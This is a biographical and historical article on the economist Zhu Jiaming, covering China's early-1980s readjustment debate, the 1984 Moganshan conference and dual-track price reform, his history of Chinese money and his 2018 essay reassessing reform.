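# Zhu Jiaming: from 1980s Chinese reform economist to commentator on the digital economy and AI

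## China's early reforms and the four young economists who advised on them

Zhu Jiaming (朱嘉明) is a Chinese economist who, around 1980, was one of four young people in Beijing advising the country's leaders on its troubled planned economy. In 1984 he helped start the Moganshan conference, a meeting of young economists on urban reform. He later worked and taught abroad, and he now speaks and writes in China on digital finance and artificial intelligence, where he has argued that surplus capital drives the AI economy. His career is of interest because it spans two debates that usually involve different people, one over how to bring markets into a planned economy and one over what AI does to a market economy. He is also a witness to the first debate, and Isabella Weber (2021), in *How China Escaped Shock Therapy*, a history of the 1980s price-reform debate, lists his 2013 book among the participants'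 accounts that she found invaluable.

### The planned economy and the countryside

In a planned economy, the state sets output targets and most prices and allots materials by order. Planners tell a steel mill how much to make, assign it coal and ore, fix the price of its steel and collect the profit, which then pays for new investment. As Weber puts it, all of Chinese industry was meant to work like a single factory. Planning also extended well beyond industry. The outline of the ten-year plan for 1976 to 1985, gov.cn's *1976—1985年发展国民经济十年规划纲要（草案）* (1977), has sixteen chapters, which include farming, petrochemicals, defence plants, environmental protection, schools, the assignment of workers to jobs and the standard of living.

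Planners put heavy industry first. Its output rose nearly 27-fold between 1952 and 1978, while that of light industry, which makes cloth, processed food and household goods, rose a little over eightfold, according to Lü Fangju in *经济发展与经济稳定* ("Economic development and economic stability"). The country had steel and machines but too few consumer goods. In *改革開放初期的年輕人* ("Young people in the early years of reform and opening"), Weng Yongxi (2018) recalls that at the end of the 1970s townspeople still lived on rationed grain and needed coupons for cloth. Weng was another of the four advisers, and his memoir is the fullest account of how they came to be heard.

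Villages were worse off. In Shaoxing, a county in one of China's richest farming regions, net income per head was 84.2 yuan in 1977, a former county party head told a meeting reported in the magazine *炎黄春秋* (2008). After the collective subtracted grain, straw and advances, many households ended the year in debt to it. Farmers owned no means of production except their hoes and rakes, and they needed an official's approval for a long journey.

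China's reforms are usually dated to December 1978, when the Communist Party's leadership met and called for "liberating thought". The change in farming began lower down, in places where farmers had started to divide the collective's fields among households. This was called *baochan daohu* (包产到户), contracting output to the household. The land stayed collective property, but each household took on a plot, owed the collective an agreed amount of the crop and kept the gains from anything it grew beyond that. Wan Li, the party secretary of Anhui province, and Zhao Ziyang, then the party secretary of Sichuan, allowed it to continue. According to Weng, districts that had lived on relief grain raised their output in the first year, sold a surplus in the second and built houses in the third. Weng was a reformer and this summary is surely simplified, but the improvement is not in dispute.

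Officials who remembered the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign of 1966 to 1976 against supposed capitalists in the Party, had good reason to fear approving these reforms. Caixin's *Du Runsheng's Work on Rural Reforms Underpinned Early Market Economy* (2018) credits Du, a rural policy specialist, with much of the groundwork. He made approval safer by calling household contracting a "responsibility system", a term that sounded neither socialist nor capitalist, and by arguing that each locality should choose the form that suited it. Approval still came slowly. According to a discussion on The East is Read, leaders disagreed before both Central Document No. 75 of 1980 and the No. 1 Document of 1982, and no single leader should get the credit.

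Reform came later to the cities because factories were harder to free from planning than farms. A farming household could eat part of its crop and sell the rest. A factory depended on coal and parts that planners allotted to other people's orders, and its manager could learn very little from the prices at which it bought and sold. Planners had kept raw materials and energy cheap, on the Soviet pattern, so a manager free to pursue profit could make it by burning underpriced coal, while mine managers had no reason to dig more. Freeing one enterprise therefore also meant changing the orders and prices of the enterprises it dealt with. Until 1984 the cities had only trial schemes, which let enterprises make some decisions and keep a share of profits. The economist Barry Naughton describes the urban reforms of 1984 and 1985 as a new wave after several frustrating years, which included a conservative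 backlash in 1981 and 1982.

### Zhu's generation and first posts

Weng places Zhu among the "old three classes" (老三届), the people who were in secondary school when the Cultural Revolution began in 1966. He also places him among the young people who had worked on farms or in factories and who met in groups of seven or eight, sometimes a hundred, to argue about what China should do next. Weng himself had spent eight years in a village in Inner Mongolia before studying international politics at Peking University, and he worked at the State Agricultural Commission from 1979. The other two of the four economists were Wang Qishan and Huang Jiangnan.

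Lack of a degree was less of an obstacle in those years than it later became. Wang Xiaolu, an economist of the same age group, had finished only junior high school and had worked for more than six years in villages and four in mines and factories. In 1978, on the strength of one article about reform, the new Chinese Academy of Social Sciences made him an editor at *Unfinished Drafts*. This was an "internal" journal, circulated among officials and researchers but not sold on newsstands. Andrew Batson, who has translated parts of Wang's recollections, explains that such journals were a main channel for getting ideas into government. According to Wang, surveys of farm households in Anhui that the journal printed in 1979 and 1980 helped win officials over to household contracting.

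By February 1984 Zhu had a post at the State Council's Technical Economic Research Center, a research body under China's cabinet. Huang was then at the Academy's Institute of Industrial Economics, and Wang Qishan was at the Rural Policy Research Office of the Party's Secretariat. All three then worked in the institutions that prepared policy. In 1980 they had been a study group that jokingly called itself "Combine" (康拜因), after the harvester, because its members worked jointly.

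### The meeting with Zhao Ziyang

The invitation came through another internal publication. On a research trip to Inner Mongolia, Weng had talked with friends about China's revival over a hundred years, and the state news agency Xinhua printed the talk in a bulletin for senior officials. Zhao Ziyang read it. One Saturday morning he called Weng to Zhongnanhai, the leadership's compound in Beijing, and asked about a line that criticized China's foreign policy without elaborating.

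Weng answered that the treasury was almost empty and that much of its money was going to war preparations, because Mao had defined the age as one of war and revolution. Weng thought that judgement was out of date. He believed war with either the United States or the Soviet Union was unlikely in the next twenty years, so the state could cut troops, weapons and military spending and put the savings into the economy. They talked from nine until noon, when a secretary reminded Zhao that he had a foreign visitor at half past one. Zhao proposed that they continue discussing the economy on Monday, and Weng asked to bring the other three economists.

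On the Monday, the four sat across a long table from senior officials in a State Council conference room from 2 p.m. to 7 p.m. Zhao remarked that no one around thirty years old had ever been in that room before.

The date of this meeting is uncertain. One account puts it at the end of 1979 and calls Zhao premier, but he did not become premier until 1980, a year that ChinaFile's *What would China look today had Zhao Ziyang survived* confirms. In August 1979 he was still giving the closing speech to a meeting of Sichuan's local party secretaries. Weng dates the meeting to the autumn of 1980 and calls Zhao premier, which fits the setting he describes, a State Council room with a foreign guest waiting. The group's earliest recorded paper also supports the later date. It is dated 2 December 1980, weeks after an autumn meeting but nearly a year after one in late 1979. Weng was writing more than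 thirty-five years later and gives no day, so an earlier, smaller encounter is possible, but autumn 1980 is the better-supported date for the meeting he describes.

### The case for readjustment

The four told Zhao that the economy should slow down. According to Weng's summary, they opposed the leadership's policy of rapid growth, arguing that the economy was in a structural crisis and needed at least one or two years of readjustment to recover.

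The four economists used "structural" to mean that the parts of the economy had grown out of proportion. More investment may help an economy that is merely sluggish, but it makes a structural problem worse if it is investment of the usual kind. A new steelworks takes cement, power and skilled labour away from other uses for years before it produces anything. During those years its builders earn wages and want food and clothing, which the neglected light industries and farms cannot supply. If tax revenue does not cover the cost, the state runs a deficit, and people have more money than there are goods to buy.

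In 1978 China's leadership launched 120 large projects and a drive to import whole plants, but the effort broke down the following year, according to *中国の1981～2000年工農業生産総額四倍増計画の政策決定過程*, Yu Minhao's study of how China set its growth target for 2000. The government then cut planned investment for 1979 by 9 billion yuan to pay for higher farm prices and wages. Investment still rose by 3.1 billion yuan over 1978, as ministries and provinces kept building despite the policy. The price and wage increases also cost more than planned, and the budget ended the year 17 billion yuan short.

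This helps explain why, in Weng's account, the four were arguing for readjustment against the leadership in late 1980, even though it had been official policy since the spring of 1979. The most likely explanation is that they were attacking what the state was doing more than what it had announced.

The group's papers carried the argument on through 1981:

| Date | Subject, from the title | Where it appeared |
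|---|---|---|
| 2 December 1980 | The economy's current difficulties, the choices open and the short-term outlook | Conference bulletin of the China Future Research Association |
| 10 January 1981 | The economic situation and readjustment | *Internal Manuscripts*, from the editors of the Party journal *Red Flag* |
| April 1981 | The stages of readjustment and reform | |
| August 1981 | A development model for Guangdong province | |
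| November 1981 | Strategy for agriculture | The academic journal *Economic Research* |
| January 1982 | Current problems of the national economy | |

The January 1981 paper is the closest in subject to the Monday meeting, and it went to influential readers through the same sort of restricted channel that had brought Weng to Zhao's notice. By April the four were writing about readjustment and reform as a sequence of several stages. The choice of Guangdong in August was topical because the province had three of China's four special economic zones, where foreign firms could invest.

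### How much the four changed

The timing makes the four look influential. They saw Zhao in the autumn and issued a paper on 2 December. From 16 to 25 December (China Daily, *Dec 16-25, 1980*, 2011), the Party's Central Committee held a working conference on the economy, which firmly backed readjustment. Austerity was already in force when the economist Maruyama Nobuo toured four Chinese cities in February 1981. Maruyama's *中国経済の「調整」と「改革」について* ("On 'readjustment' and 'reform' in the Chinese economy", 1981) found that it was holding back the reform of economic management as well as construction. By the end of that year, the results were close to what the four had asked for. Time's *Peking outlines new reforms* (1981) reported that heavy industry's output had fallen 5 per cent, light industry's had risen 12 per cent, and the budget deficit had dropped from $8 billion to $1.6 billion.

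But people with far more power had been asking for it longer. According to Wang Mengkui in *A Large-scale Economic Investigation in the Early Stages of Reform and Opening-up*, the Party set up a commission in March 1979 to decide economic policy, with the veteran planner Chen Yun as chair. Chen won over the December conference with his speech. In *Implement the Policy of Readjustment, Ensure Stability and Unity*, Deng (1980) agreed with the speech in full and said it would guide economic work for a long time. The *Red Flag* paper came out sixteen days after the conference closed, too late to have prompted its decision.

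Zhao also already supported the principle. Zhao (1979), in *搞好四川三年调整规划* ("Making a good plan for Sichuan's three years of readjustment"), had told the province's party secretaries to study the policy closely and called it positive. But he hoped in that speech that Sichuan, with its idle factories, might advance faster than the rest of the country while it readjusted, whereas the four wanted a pause first. China more or less got a pause in 1981. The four may have helped to move Zhao towards it, at a time when he had just taken over economic policy from Chen Yun and Li Xiannian. However, the only testimony for that is the memoir of one of the four, and Weng does not claim it. Chen's and Deng's backing is enough to explain the outcome without the four's influence.

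The evidence that the group had access to leaders is stronger than the evidence that it influenced policy. Weng recalls that Zhao, Wan Li, the Party leader Hu Yaobang and the vice-premier Yao Yilin continued to call in members of the group and other young researchers, at the office or at home, and took some of them on inspection trips. Weber, drawing on interviews and documents, also finds that young intellectuals and older officials formed an alliance out of a shared concern for rural reform and later defended gradual change in the price debates. Zhu's individual contribution to the Combine group's work is hard to identify because Weng describes the Monday meeting using "we".

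The group's later name, the "Four Gentlemen" (四君子), came from the press. It entered the media in November 1983 with a magazine article, published under the pen name Xin Han, about the research of "four young comrades". Three months later, Zhu and Huang proposed a national meeting for economists of their own age while in Hangzhou.

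## The 1984 Moganshan conference and Zhu's part in it

Zhu and Huang proposed the conference in February 1984 with Sun Haohui and Liu Youcheng of Zhejiang province's economic research centre. The four chose the name Symposium of Young and Middle-aged Economists and picked the hill resort of Moganshan in Zhejiang as the venue. Their timing was good, because the leadership was openly looking for ideas for most of that summer. Deng had just toured the south and wanted the country to open further, and the Party's leaders soon decided that the Central Committee would settle the direction of economic reform in October. Drafting for that meeting began in June. After more than a month, the drafters had an outline that kept the old formula of planning as the mainstay and the market as a supplement, and Hu Yaobang disliked it so much that he reorganized the team.

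### Planning the conference

Back in Beijing, Zhu and Huang won support from Zhang Gang of the newspaper *Economic Weekly* and from Wang Qishan, whose Rural Policy Research Office helped pay for the meeting. In early summer Zhu, Huang and Zhang Gang visited Nankai University in Tianjin, where the young economists liked the plan. They drafted a proposal on the train home. Young researchers could not easily call a national conference themselves, so about ten newspapers, magazines, broadcasters and Zhejiang institutes called it for them.

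On 12 June the *Economic Daily* invited papers from anyone in the country. The organizers promised to ignore connections, degrees, job titles and reputation, and by 15 August they had more than 1,300 papers, some from amateurs in local jobs. Wang Xiaolu and Zhou Qiren, a researcher on rural development, led the review. Zhu, one of their four deputies, oversaw the papers on industry. The 124 names on the final list included the organizers and a few scholars already known for their work, so fewer than one paper in ten won its author a place.

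Most of this detail comes from Chang Xiuze, a participant who published a collection of historical material on the conference in 2013. Chang was among the Nankai economists whom Zhu met that summer, and at Moganshan he sat in the discussion group that Zhu led. He saw Zhu's part closely, but he was writing about a colleague and about an event that had made his own generation well known. Weng's memoir, *改革開放初期的年輕人*, also lists Zhu among the organizers, along with Huang, Wang Qishan and Zhang Gang, though it adds Li Xianglu and leaves out Liu and Sun. Both Chang and Weng therefore support Zhu's role as a founder, but the evidence that he was a reviewer and group leader depends much more on Chang, whose list of the preparatory committee, headed by Zhang Gang, does not include Zhu.

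### Eight days at Moganshan

The conference ran from 3 to 10 September and opened in a former church. More than 180 people attended, including officials from Beijing and Zhejiang and members of the press. Participants split into seven groups rather than reading papers aloud. The groups covered prices, industrial enterprises, opening to the outside world, the role of large cities, finance, the countryside and basic theory, and each could follow the others' discussions through a daily bulletin.

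Some of the discussions went well beyond existing policy. The finance group spent a day on shareholding, and the discussion of enterprises included letting state firms go bankrupt. Both ideas were sensitive. Only a year earlier, critics in the Party had attacked the theory of a "commodity economy", one that produces for exchange, as "spiritual pollution".

After the closing session Zhu, Huang, Wang Qishan, Zhou Qiren and Xu Jing'an, an official at the State Commission for Restructuring the Economic System, took charge of turning the discussions into reports for the leadership. By 15 September they had eight, two on prices and the others on the open coastal cities, small state and collective enterprises, finance, shareholding, grain and rural industry, and the economic functions of government. Thirty years later another participant, Hua Sheng, listed the conference's topics for Gu Xin's China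 Securities Journal article *莫干山会议亲历者* (2014) ("Participants in the Moganshan conference"). His list matches the titles of seven of the reports almost exactly and omits only the one on government.

### Zhu's case for opening the interior

Zhu led the group on foreign trade and investment. Its members came from Shanghai, Tianjin, Guangzhou and the Shekou industrial zone, which a Hong Kong company ran, but also from inland Shaanxi and Inner Mongolia. Where they came from mattered because the government was opening fourteen coastal cities to foreign business that year, in addition to the four special economic zones. The group agreed that these cities needed a new economic system and might become the breakthrough for reform nationwide. Its members disagreed over what the rest of the country should do in the meantime.

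Economists from Shanghai, among them Chen Shenshen, stressed the coast's ability to attract foreign investment. Many economists then believed that technology and growth would move down a "gradient" from the advanced coast to the middle of the country and finally to the west. The case for this theory is that foreign capital was scarce, and a port with skilled workers, electricity and railways could make more of it than a remote province could. Guo Fansheng, a researcher for the Party committee of Inner Mongolia, challenged the theory.

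Zhu wrote the group's report and sided partly with each side. He accepted that the coast should open, but he argued that the interior should open too and that the state had to consider the country as a whole. The price system of the time strengthens this argument. Inland provinces supplied much of the country's cheap coal and raw materials. If only the coast could sell to foreigners, coastal factories would turn underpriced inland materials into exports and keep the gain. But opening everywhere at once would have spread limited money and expertise very thinly, and Zhu's proposal left the government to decide which places came first.

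His other contribution was a paper with He Weiwen on bringing in advanced technology while protecting national industry. The *Economic Daily* printed it on 11 October, in the last of five instalments that carried 18 of the conference's papers. The two aims conflict. A factory that buys a foreign production line gets better output quickly, but the Chinese firm that might have built the line loses an order and a chance to learn. Protection keeps that firm in business, though its technology may stay backward as a result.

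Neither the report nor the paper was about the subject that made the conference famous.

### The price debate

The organizers added a group on prices only when they arrived, and it produced the longest and most heated argument of the week. Almost everyone agreed that the price system had to change, but they disagreed about how.

Tian Yuan, of the State Council's Price Research Center, wanted the state to keep setting most prices but to adjust them, for instance by raising the price of coal towards the cost of mining it. Zhou Xiaochuan, a future governor of China's central bank, favoured many small recalculations in quick succession. He, Lou Jiwei and Li Jiange argued that price reform need not burden the budget further. Adjustment lets the government see each step coming, but it requires planners to work out the right price for thousands of goods, and every correction changes the costs on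 which they based the other prices.

Zhang Weiying, a graduate student from Northwest University in Xi'an, wanted to let supply and demand set prices. This would spare planners the impossible task of calculating them, but it would hurt everyone who depended on cheap goods. The state was already spending more than a fifth of its budget on subsidies, mainly to hold down the price of daily necessities in the cities.

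Hua Sheng, He Jiacheng and other graduate students of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed combining the two approaches, adjusting prices and freeing them. Xu Jing'an took up the idea in *Two Approaches to Price Reform*, the report that went to the leadership. Xu wrote that the approaches did not contradict each other, and that the state should free prices where it could and adjust them where it could.

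### How a dual-track price works

In a dual-track price system, a factory sells its planned output at the state price and anything above the plan at a market price. Suppose that a steel mill must deliver 100 tonnes to the plan at 600 yuan a tonne, and that this steel costs 500 yuan a tonne to make. The mill could make 20 tonnes more, but overtime and extra coal would raise the cost of those to 800 yuan each. Factories outside the plan are short of steel and would pay 1,000 yuan. The numbers are invented, but they show why the rule for the last 20 tonnes matters so much:

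| Price the mill may charge for the extra 20 tonnes | Gain or loss on each | Mill's total profit |
|---|---|---|
| It makes none | | 10,000 yuan |
| 600 yuan, the state price | −200 yuan | 6,000 yuan |
| 720 yuan, the state price plus 20 per cent | −80 yuan | 8,400 yuan |
| 1,000 yuan, the market price | +200 yuan | 14,000 yuan |

The manager stops at 100 tonnes if extra steel must be sold at the state price, even though buyers would pay more for it than it costs to make. If the extra steel can be sold at the market price, the manager makes all 120. The planned customers still get their 100 tonnes at 600 yuan, so they lose nothing, which made the system much easier to introduce than a general freeing of prices. The system can also shrink the plan's share of output without abolishing the plan. If the quota stays at 100 tonnes while the mill's output grows to 300, two thirds of the steel sells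 at the market price. Zhao Ziyang used this effect when he told the supply authorities to keep the central plan the same size.

The trouble comes from the 400-yuan gap between the two prices. Anyone who can obtain 10 tonnes of planned steel for 6,000 yuan can resell it for 10,000 and earn 4,000 yuan without producing anything. The mill is tempted too, since it gains 400 yuan on every tonne that it withholds from a planned customer and sells on the market. Officials who allotted planned goods could in effect sell their signatures. People in Beijing used the slang term *daoye* (倒爷) for traders who made their living by buying cheaply through connections and selling at a higher price. When a higher market price widens the gap, the honest mill earns more by producing more, but the reseller also earns more.

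### Whether the conference produced the policy

According to Weng, the conference participants proposed the dual-track system, in which planned and market prices would exist side by side, with the planned part shrinking and the market part growing, and the government then made this its policy. Hua Sheng gives a similar account. He told Gu Xin that the combination of freeing and adjusting, "also called the dual-track system", was the first of the conference's ideas that the leadership took up, and that this is why people link the system with the conference.

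Representatives of the conference briefed Zhang Jingfu, the state councillor who oversaw planning and reform, and on 20 September he wrote that the report, *Two Approaches to Price Reform*, was of great reference value. On 10 October Zhao called it "very enlightening" and said the main question was how to flexibly combine freeing prices and adjusting them without causing large shocks.

Factories could already sell output above the plan under rules the State Council had issued on 10 May 1984, nearly four months before the Moganshan conference. China aktuell's *Neue Entscheidungsbefugnisse für Staatsbetriebe* (1984) ("New decision-making powers for state enterprises") described the rules in detail within weeks. Steel mills could sell 2 per cent of their planned output and everything they made beyond it. Producers of coal, cement, copper and about a dozen other materials could sell all their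 output above the plan. They could set the price themselves or negotiate it with the buyer, as long as it stayed within 20 per cent of the state price, and they had to keep separate accounts for these sales.

By May, the state's rules allowed two price tracks but kept the second within 20 per cent of the first. In the steel example, a mill could charge at most 720 yuan for a tonne that cost 800, so it would have had no reason to make it. The government lifted the 20 per cent limit in January 1985, and in March the State Council formally ended price control over producer goods outside the plan. If the conference changed anything, it was most likely this limit.

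The dates are consistent with that, but they also show that Zhao was ahead of the young economists in some respects. On 9 September, before they had written any reports, he sent the Politburo's Standing Committee a paper on economic reform that put prices first. His comment of 10 October also listed cases in which China was already combining the two methods successfully. For example, the state had been buying so much grain above the farmers' quotas, at a higher price, that the average price had risen without a decree, and the price of coal from cooperative deals outside the plan had fallen. Zhao seems to have valued the report because it explained something he could see working and gave him a reason to go further.

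Xu's report was also less specific than the policy that people later traced to it, which set two prices for the same good, such as steel. Its call to free what one can and adjust what one can may mean only that different goods should be treated differently, with buttons at market prices and coal at state prices. The Central Committee's decision of October 1984 was similar, as summarised in *Relations between Hong Kong and China 1987* (1987), a British Foreign Office file. The market was largely to determine the prices of farm products, small everyday articles, services and repairs, while reform elsewhere was to proceed step by step. Setting two prices for one good had precedents in the May rules and, before them, in the fixed deliveries of household contracting.

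The conference seems to have given an existing practice a rationale and a hearing, and it probably helped persuade leaders to let the market track run freely. The two written comments and the timing support this conclusion, but not the claim that the participants invented the system.

It is also unclear which participants deserve credit for the dual-track price reform. The state named Hua Sheng and He Jiacheng national experts for their work on it. Zhang Weiying, who had argued for freeing prices, received the China Economic Theory Innovation Award in 2011 for a "pioneering contribution to the dual-track price reform", according to Le Cercle des économistes' *Weiying Zhang*. The interviewer in radio.finance's *Challenges to China's market reform model* also credits Zhang's Moganshan paper with starting the gradual approach, whereas Sinification's *The Industrial Policy Debate of 2016* connects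 him with the system through his later work at the State Commission for Restructuring the Economic System. These claims conflict less than they appear to, because freeing prices in stages leaves planned and market prices side by side until the last stage. A person may therefore deserve credit for the stages without having designed the two tracks as a system. Either way, the candidates are Zhang, Hua and He, with Xu as the author of the report. Zhu is not among them, and his claim to credit is that he helped bring them together.

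Boston University's *Webinar Summary* of a talk by Weber credits a wider group. In Weber's account, the dual-track reformers were one of two main camps in the debates of the 1980s, and were young intellectuals who had taught themselves from Marxist classics, Maoism and Western social science. On this view, Moganshan was one episode in a longer argument that continued after the conference. Weber says China prepared to free prices all at once two times during the decade, but held back each time.

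At least one economist who had worked on the reforms also later criticized the dual track, arguing that the government adopted it at the end of 1984 to avoid real price reform, and that it created distortions too severe for any systematic measure to fix. Deng wanted to move beyond it in 1988, but news of the planned price rises leaked, shoppers emptied the stores, and the government shelved the reform. The two tracks merged only after 1992. By the spring of 1993, according to research by Zhou Qiren that Gu Xin cites, the market set prices for 95 per cent of retail goods and 85 per cent of producer goods by value.

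### Zhu's work after the conference

The conference made its participants sought-after advisers. Henan's party secretary and governor went to Beijing to recruit a consulting group for their province, and Zhu, Huang and Wang Qishan joined it. Shanghai asked the *Economic Daily* to assemble a similar group. Other participants went into the central government. According to Wang Xiaolu (translated by Batson), Zhao approved a plan in 1984 to bring younger researchers together in an institute under the State Commission for Restructuring the Economic System. Zhang Weiying joined it after finishing his degree. *China's Economic Think Tanks* describes it as one of three institutes of young economists that argued over strategy from 1984 to 1986, each identified with its own reform programme.

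Zhu's own base was the journal *Young and Middle-Aged Economic Forum* (中青年经济论坛), which the participants had agreed at Moganshan to start and which first appeared in Tianjin in April 1985. Its first editorial board had 36 members, 24 of whom, including Zhu, had been at the conference. In 1986 he became editor-in-chief, with Huang as one of his deputies, and the board added 13 members, including Hua Sheng and Xu Jing'an. Unlike the internal bulletins that had published the Four Gentlemen's early papers, the journal was essentially an unofficial academic publication, and it became one of the most influential journals in Chinese economics. Zhu was also one of 125 authors chosen for a second symposium, held in Tianjin in 1985, which drew 2,615 papers, about twice as many as the first.

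In these years he also held research posts at the international research institute of CITIC, the state investment company that China had set up in 1979 to bring in foreign capital, and at a research centre for Western China. The exact dates are uncertain, but he held both posts before he left the country in 1989. They fitted the subject of his Moganshan report on opening, since CITIC dealt with foreign investors and the west was the part of the interior with the least access to them.

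## Work abroad and the 2018 reassessment of reform

Zhu left China in 1989. Zhao Ziyang, who had consulted the Four Gentlemen and praised the Moganshan report on prices, lost power that year after the protests in Tiananmen Square. The timing suggests that Zhu left for political reasons, but the biographical notes printed with his later work do not give a reason or a month. In *中國改革* ("China's reform"), Zhu (2018) discusses 1989 in a single sentence, writing that leadership changes in 1986 and 1989 altered reform's original course.

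The author's note to that essay lists his work abroad without dates. He was an economist at the United Nations Industrial Development Organization and taught at several universities in Europe and America, including the University of Vienna, where he was teaching in 2012. By February 2018 he was a visiting professor at National Taiwan University in Taipei. It is uncertain when he resumed public work in mainland China, but by December 2026 he was addressing a conference on listed companies in Hefei, as the business news site 每经网 reported in *经济学家朱嘉明* (2026) ("The economist Zhu Jiaming").

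### The book on Chinese money

Zhu's main work from the Vienna years is *从自由到垄断* ("From freedom to monopoly"), a two-volume history published in Taipei in 2012. According to its subtitle, it covers two thousand years of China's monetary economy. In the part on the present day, Zhu explains what he means by monopoly. During the first thirty years of the People's Republic, money stagnated and China's finances were cut off from the world's. Money returned over the next thirty years, but nearly all the banks that handled it had grown out of the planned economy and still depended on the government. Zhu argues that government, banks and state firms had formed an alliance, which he calls a new kind of state monopoly capitalism.

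The alliance split the credit market in two. State firms had more capital than they could use, while private firms had too little and had to borrow from private lenders at rates far above the official one. Zhu saw the 2011 lending crisis in Wenzhou, a city known for its private businesses, as a symptom of this split.

He also thought that China was creating too much money. Growth depended on exports, which brought in foreign currency, and the central bank issued more yuan as its foreign reserves grew. Factories already had more capacity than they needed, so the extra money tended to go into finance and services, or abroad, leaving manufacturers without the capital to improve their technology. Zhu was sceptical of forecasts that China's economy would be more than twice the size of America's by 2030, and those forecasts have since come to look less likely.

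In 2012 Zhu still favored a larger role for the market, writing that the free market had a future, that government planning could not replace it, and that China had much left to do to liberalize its financial system. He accused the country's mainstream economists of serving monopolies while the public saw them as champions of the free market. In 2018, however, he criticized market economists for believing in the market too much.

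### Why Zhu thought the goal of reform was out of date

The 2018 essay appeared in *Twenty-First Century*, a Chinese University of Hong Kong journal that had asked four participants and witnesses to look back on forty years of reform. Weng's memoir was in the same issue. Zhu wrote almost nothing about himself in the essay and did not mention Moganshan or dual-track prices.

Zhu begins by arguing that China's leaders reformed the planned economy to strengthen socialism, but the reforms kept pushing against the limits that socialism set. In 1981, for example, there was a three-month debate over whether hiring workers counted as exploitation. It ended with a ruling that an employer with fewer than eight workers was not an exploiter, based on a passage in Marx's *Capital* about small masters and capitalists. Private business soon grew beyond what that kind of reasoning could justify.

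In 1992 the Party made a "socialist market economy" its goal. The phrase suited both those who wanted to keep socialism and those who wanted markets to replace central planning. In Zhu's view it was already out of date, because the market economies that China meant to learn from had changed. Western governments intervened more than before, especially through their central banks, and the 2008 financial crisis exposed the weaknesses of their economic system. In China, government and market had been entangled since soon after reform began. Zhu concluded that China could no longer take the classic route, in which markets develop by themselves, and that the textbook idea of "perfect competition", where no buyer or seller can influence a price, was a utopia.

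By 2018, Zhu thought it was outdated to ask whether China had built a true market economy yet. He compared the question to a Chinese fable in which a man drops his sword from a moving boat and notches the hull to mark where it fell. He thought it was more useful to ask how to regulate the market and limit the government's power, because a market left to itself may run out of control, but officials with too much power over it institutionalize corruption.

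The historical point is sound, but it proves less than Zhu wants. No country has perfect competition, but many with large governments let private firms compete for credit and customers on roughly equal terms. Even if China could not have had the free market of the nineteenth century, it may have been able to allow much more competition than it had in 2018.

### From agents of reform to its losers

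The essay is most forceful on the people who carried out reform. The first were farmers, who started household contracting and gained from it, but the most energetic of them then left for building sites and factories, where they worked without basic rights. Urban workers welcomed the enterprise reforms of the 1980s, even though these ended guaranteed jobs and equal pay. In the 1990s many state firms closed or merged, and many of the same workers lost their jobs. As they aged, they could not find new ones and came to depend on social security.

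By 2018, Zhu argues, the leading figures of reform were very rich entrepreneurs such as Jack Ma of Alibaba and Ren Zhengfei of Huawei. In his account, China's reform pushed its first supporters to the margins and turned some of them into opponents, whereas the enemies of a revolution are clear from the start.

Most farmers and workers were "losers" in that they lost ground relative to others, and lost security and standing, but their incomes still grew. By Zhu's figures, output per head rose from $229 in 1978 to $8,126 in 2016, and he accepted that absolute poverty fell and that living standards rose faster in China than anywhere else. He thought this growth explained why society stayed stable as the gap between rich and poor widened, but he doubted that it would be enough in future. He wanted China to keep growing fast while building up welfare, though he admitted that it was far from being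 able to afford a welfare state.

Ownership changed too. Before reform, large enterprises belonged in theory to "the whole people", and officials ran them on the people's behalf. Around 2000, according to Zhu, one camp wanted private business to become the mainstay of the economy, another wanted workers to be masters of their enterprises again, and a third hoped for a balance between state and private firms. Instead, state companies reorganized with shareholders prevailed, and the main sign of their success was the stock-market listing of the state banks after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. By 2018 state firms were also investing in private ones, and Zhu expected this to continue.

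The new state companies had shares and, in many cases, outside investors, so this was not a return to 1978. But it does not fit easily with his claim that private entrepreneurs had become the core of reform. He does say that conditions for private business had worsened since about 2010, so he may mean that a few very large private firms gained influence while most others lost room to grow.

### How reforms led to harder reforms

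In his subtitle, Zhu calls reform "a long-term historical movement tending towards complexity". One of his examples is rural reform, which dealt with the poverty of the communes but was followed by a large population of migrant workers who needed homes, insurance and new jobs in the cities. Another is the processing industries China had longed for, which then produced too much, so factories closed and workers lost their jobs. In 1980, he writes, the words "agriculture, light industry, heavy industry" were enough to describe the structure of the economy, but in 2018 they no longer were.

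He concluded from this that practice still moved faster than any plan, and that decisions should continue to come from below as well as from above. He was answering later critics of Deng's approach, which Deng had compared to crossing a river by feeling for the stones. These critics wanted a "top-level design", a plan for the whole system drawn up at the centre. Zhu's examples support him, since nobody in 1980 could have planned for the internet or for several hundred million people moving to cities. However, some of these problems come with growth in any country, and reform caused them only by causing the growth.

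### Where the money went

In 2018 Zhu returned to the subject of his book, asking why China had avoided runaway inflation even though its M2, a broad measure of money made up of cash and most bank deposits, had been far larger than its GDP since the 1990s. He writes that the most important of many reasons was property, which became a "black hole" for money.

M2 is the amount of money on a given day, while GDP is a year's output, so it is not alarming in itself for M2 to exceed GDP. The puzzle is how money can keep growing faster than output without pushing up prices. Suppose a town has 1,000 yuan, people spend each yuan once a year, and only bread is for sale. If there are 1,000 loaves, each costs 1 yuan. Then the amount of money doubles to 2,000 yuan, but the bakers make only 1,100 loaves. The table shows what happens to prices with and without a housing market in which nine flats are sold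 each year.

| | Money | Loaves sold | Spent on bread | Price of a loaf | Spent on flats | Price of a flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | | |
| Money doubles, no flats for sale | 2,000 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 1.82 | | |
| Money doubles, flats for sale | 2,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1.00 | 900 | 100 |
| Money triples, flats for sale | 3,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1.00 | 1,800 | 200 |

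The price of bread rises by 82 per cent without flats but does not change with them, even when the town has three times as much money as before. All the inflation is then in property, so a consumer price index based on bread would not show it. The price of a flat doubles between the last two rows.

Zhu traces property's role to public ownership of land. The state owns all urban land and has the final say over the villages' collective land. The next step in the argument, which he does not spell out, is probably that a single seller can release land slowly. If many private owners could build on their land whenever prices rose, the town would have more than nine flats for sale, and each would cost less.

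The "black hole" image is misleading in one respect, because the money spent on a flat still exists and now belongs to the seller. Bread stays cheap in the example only if sellers keep the money in the bank or spend it on other flats. A developer who uses it to pay builders puts it back into the market for bread. Property lending also creates money, since a bank that grants a mortgage adds a new deposit to the system. The property boom therefore helped cause the growth in M2 as well as giving the money somewhere to go.

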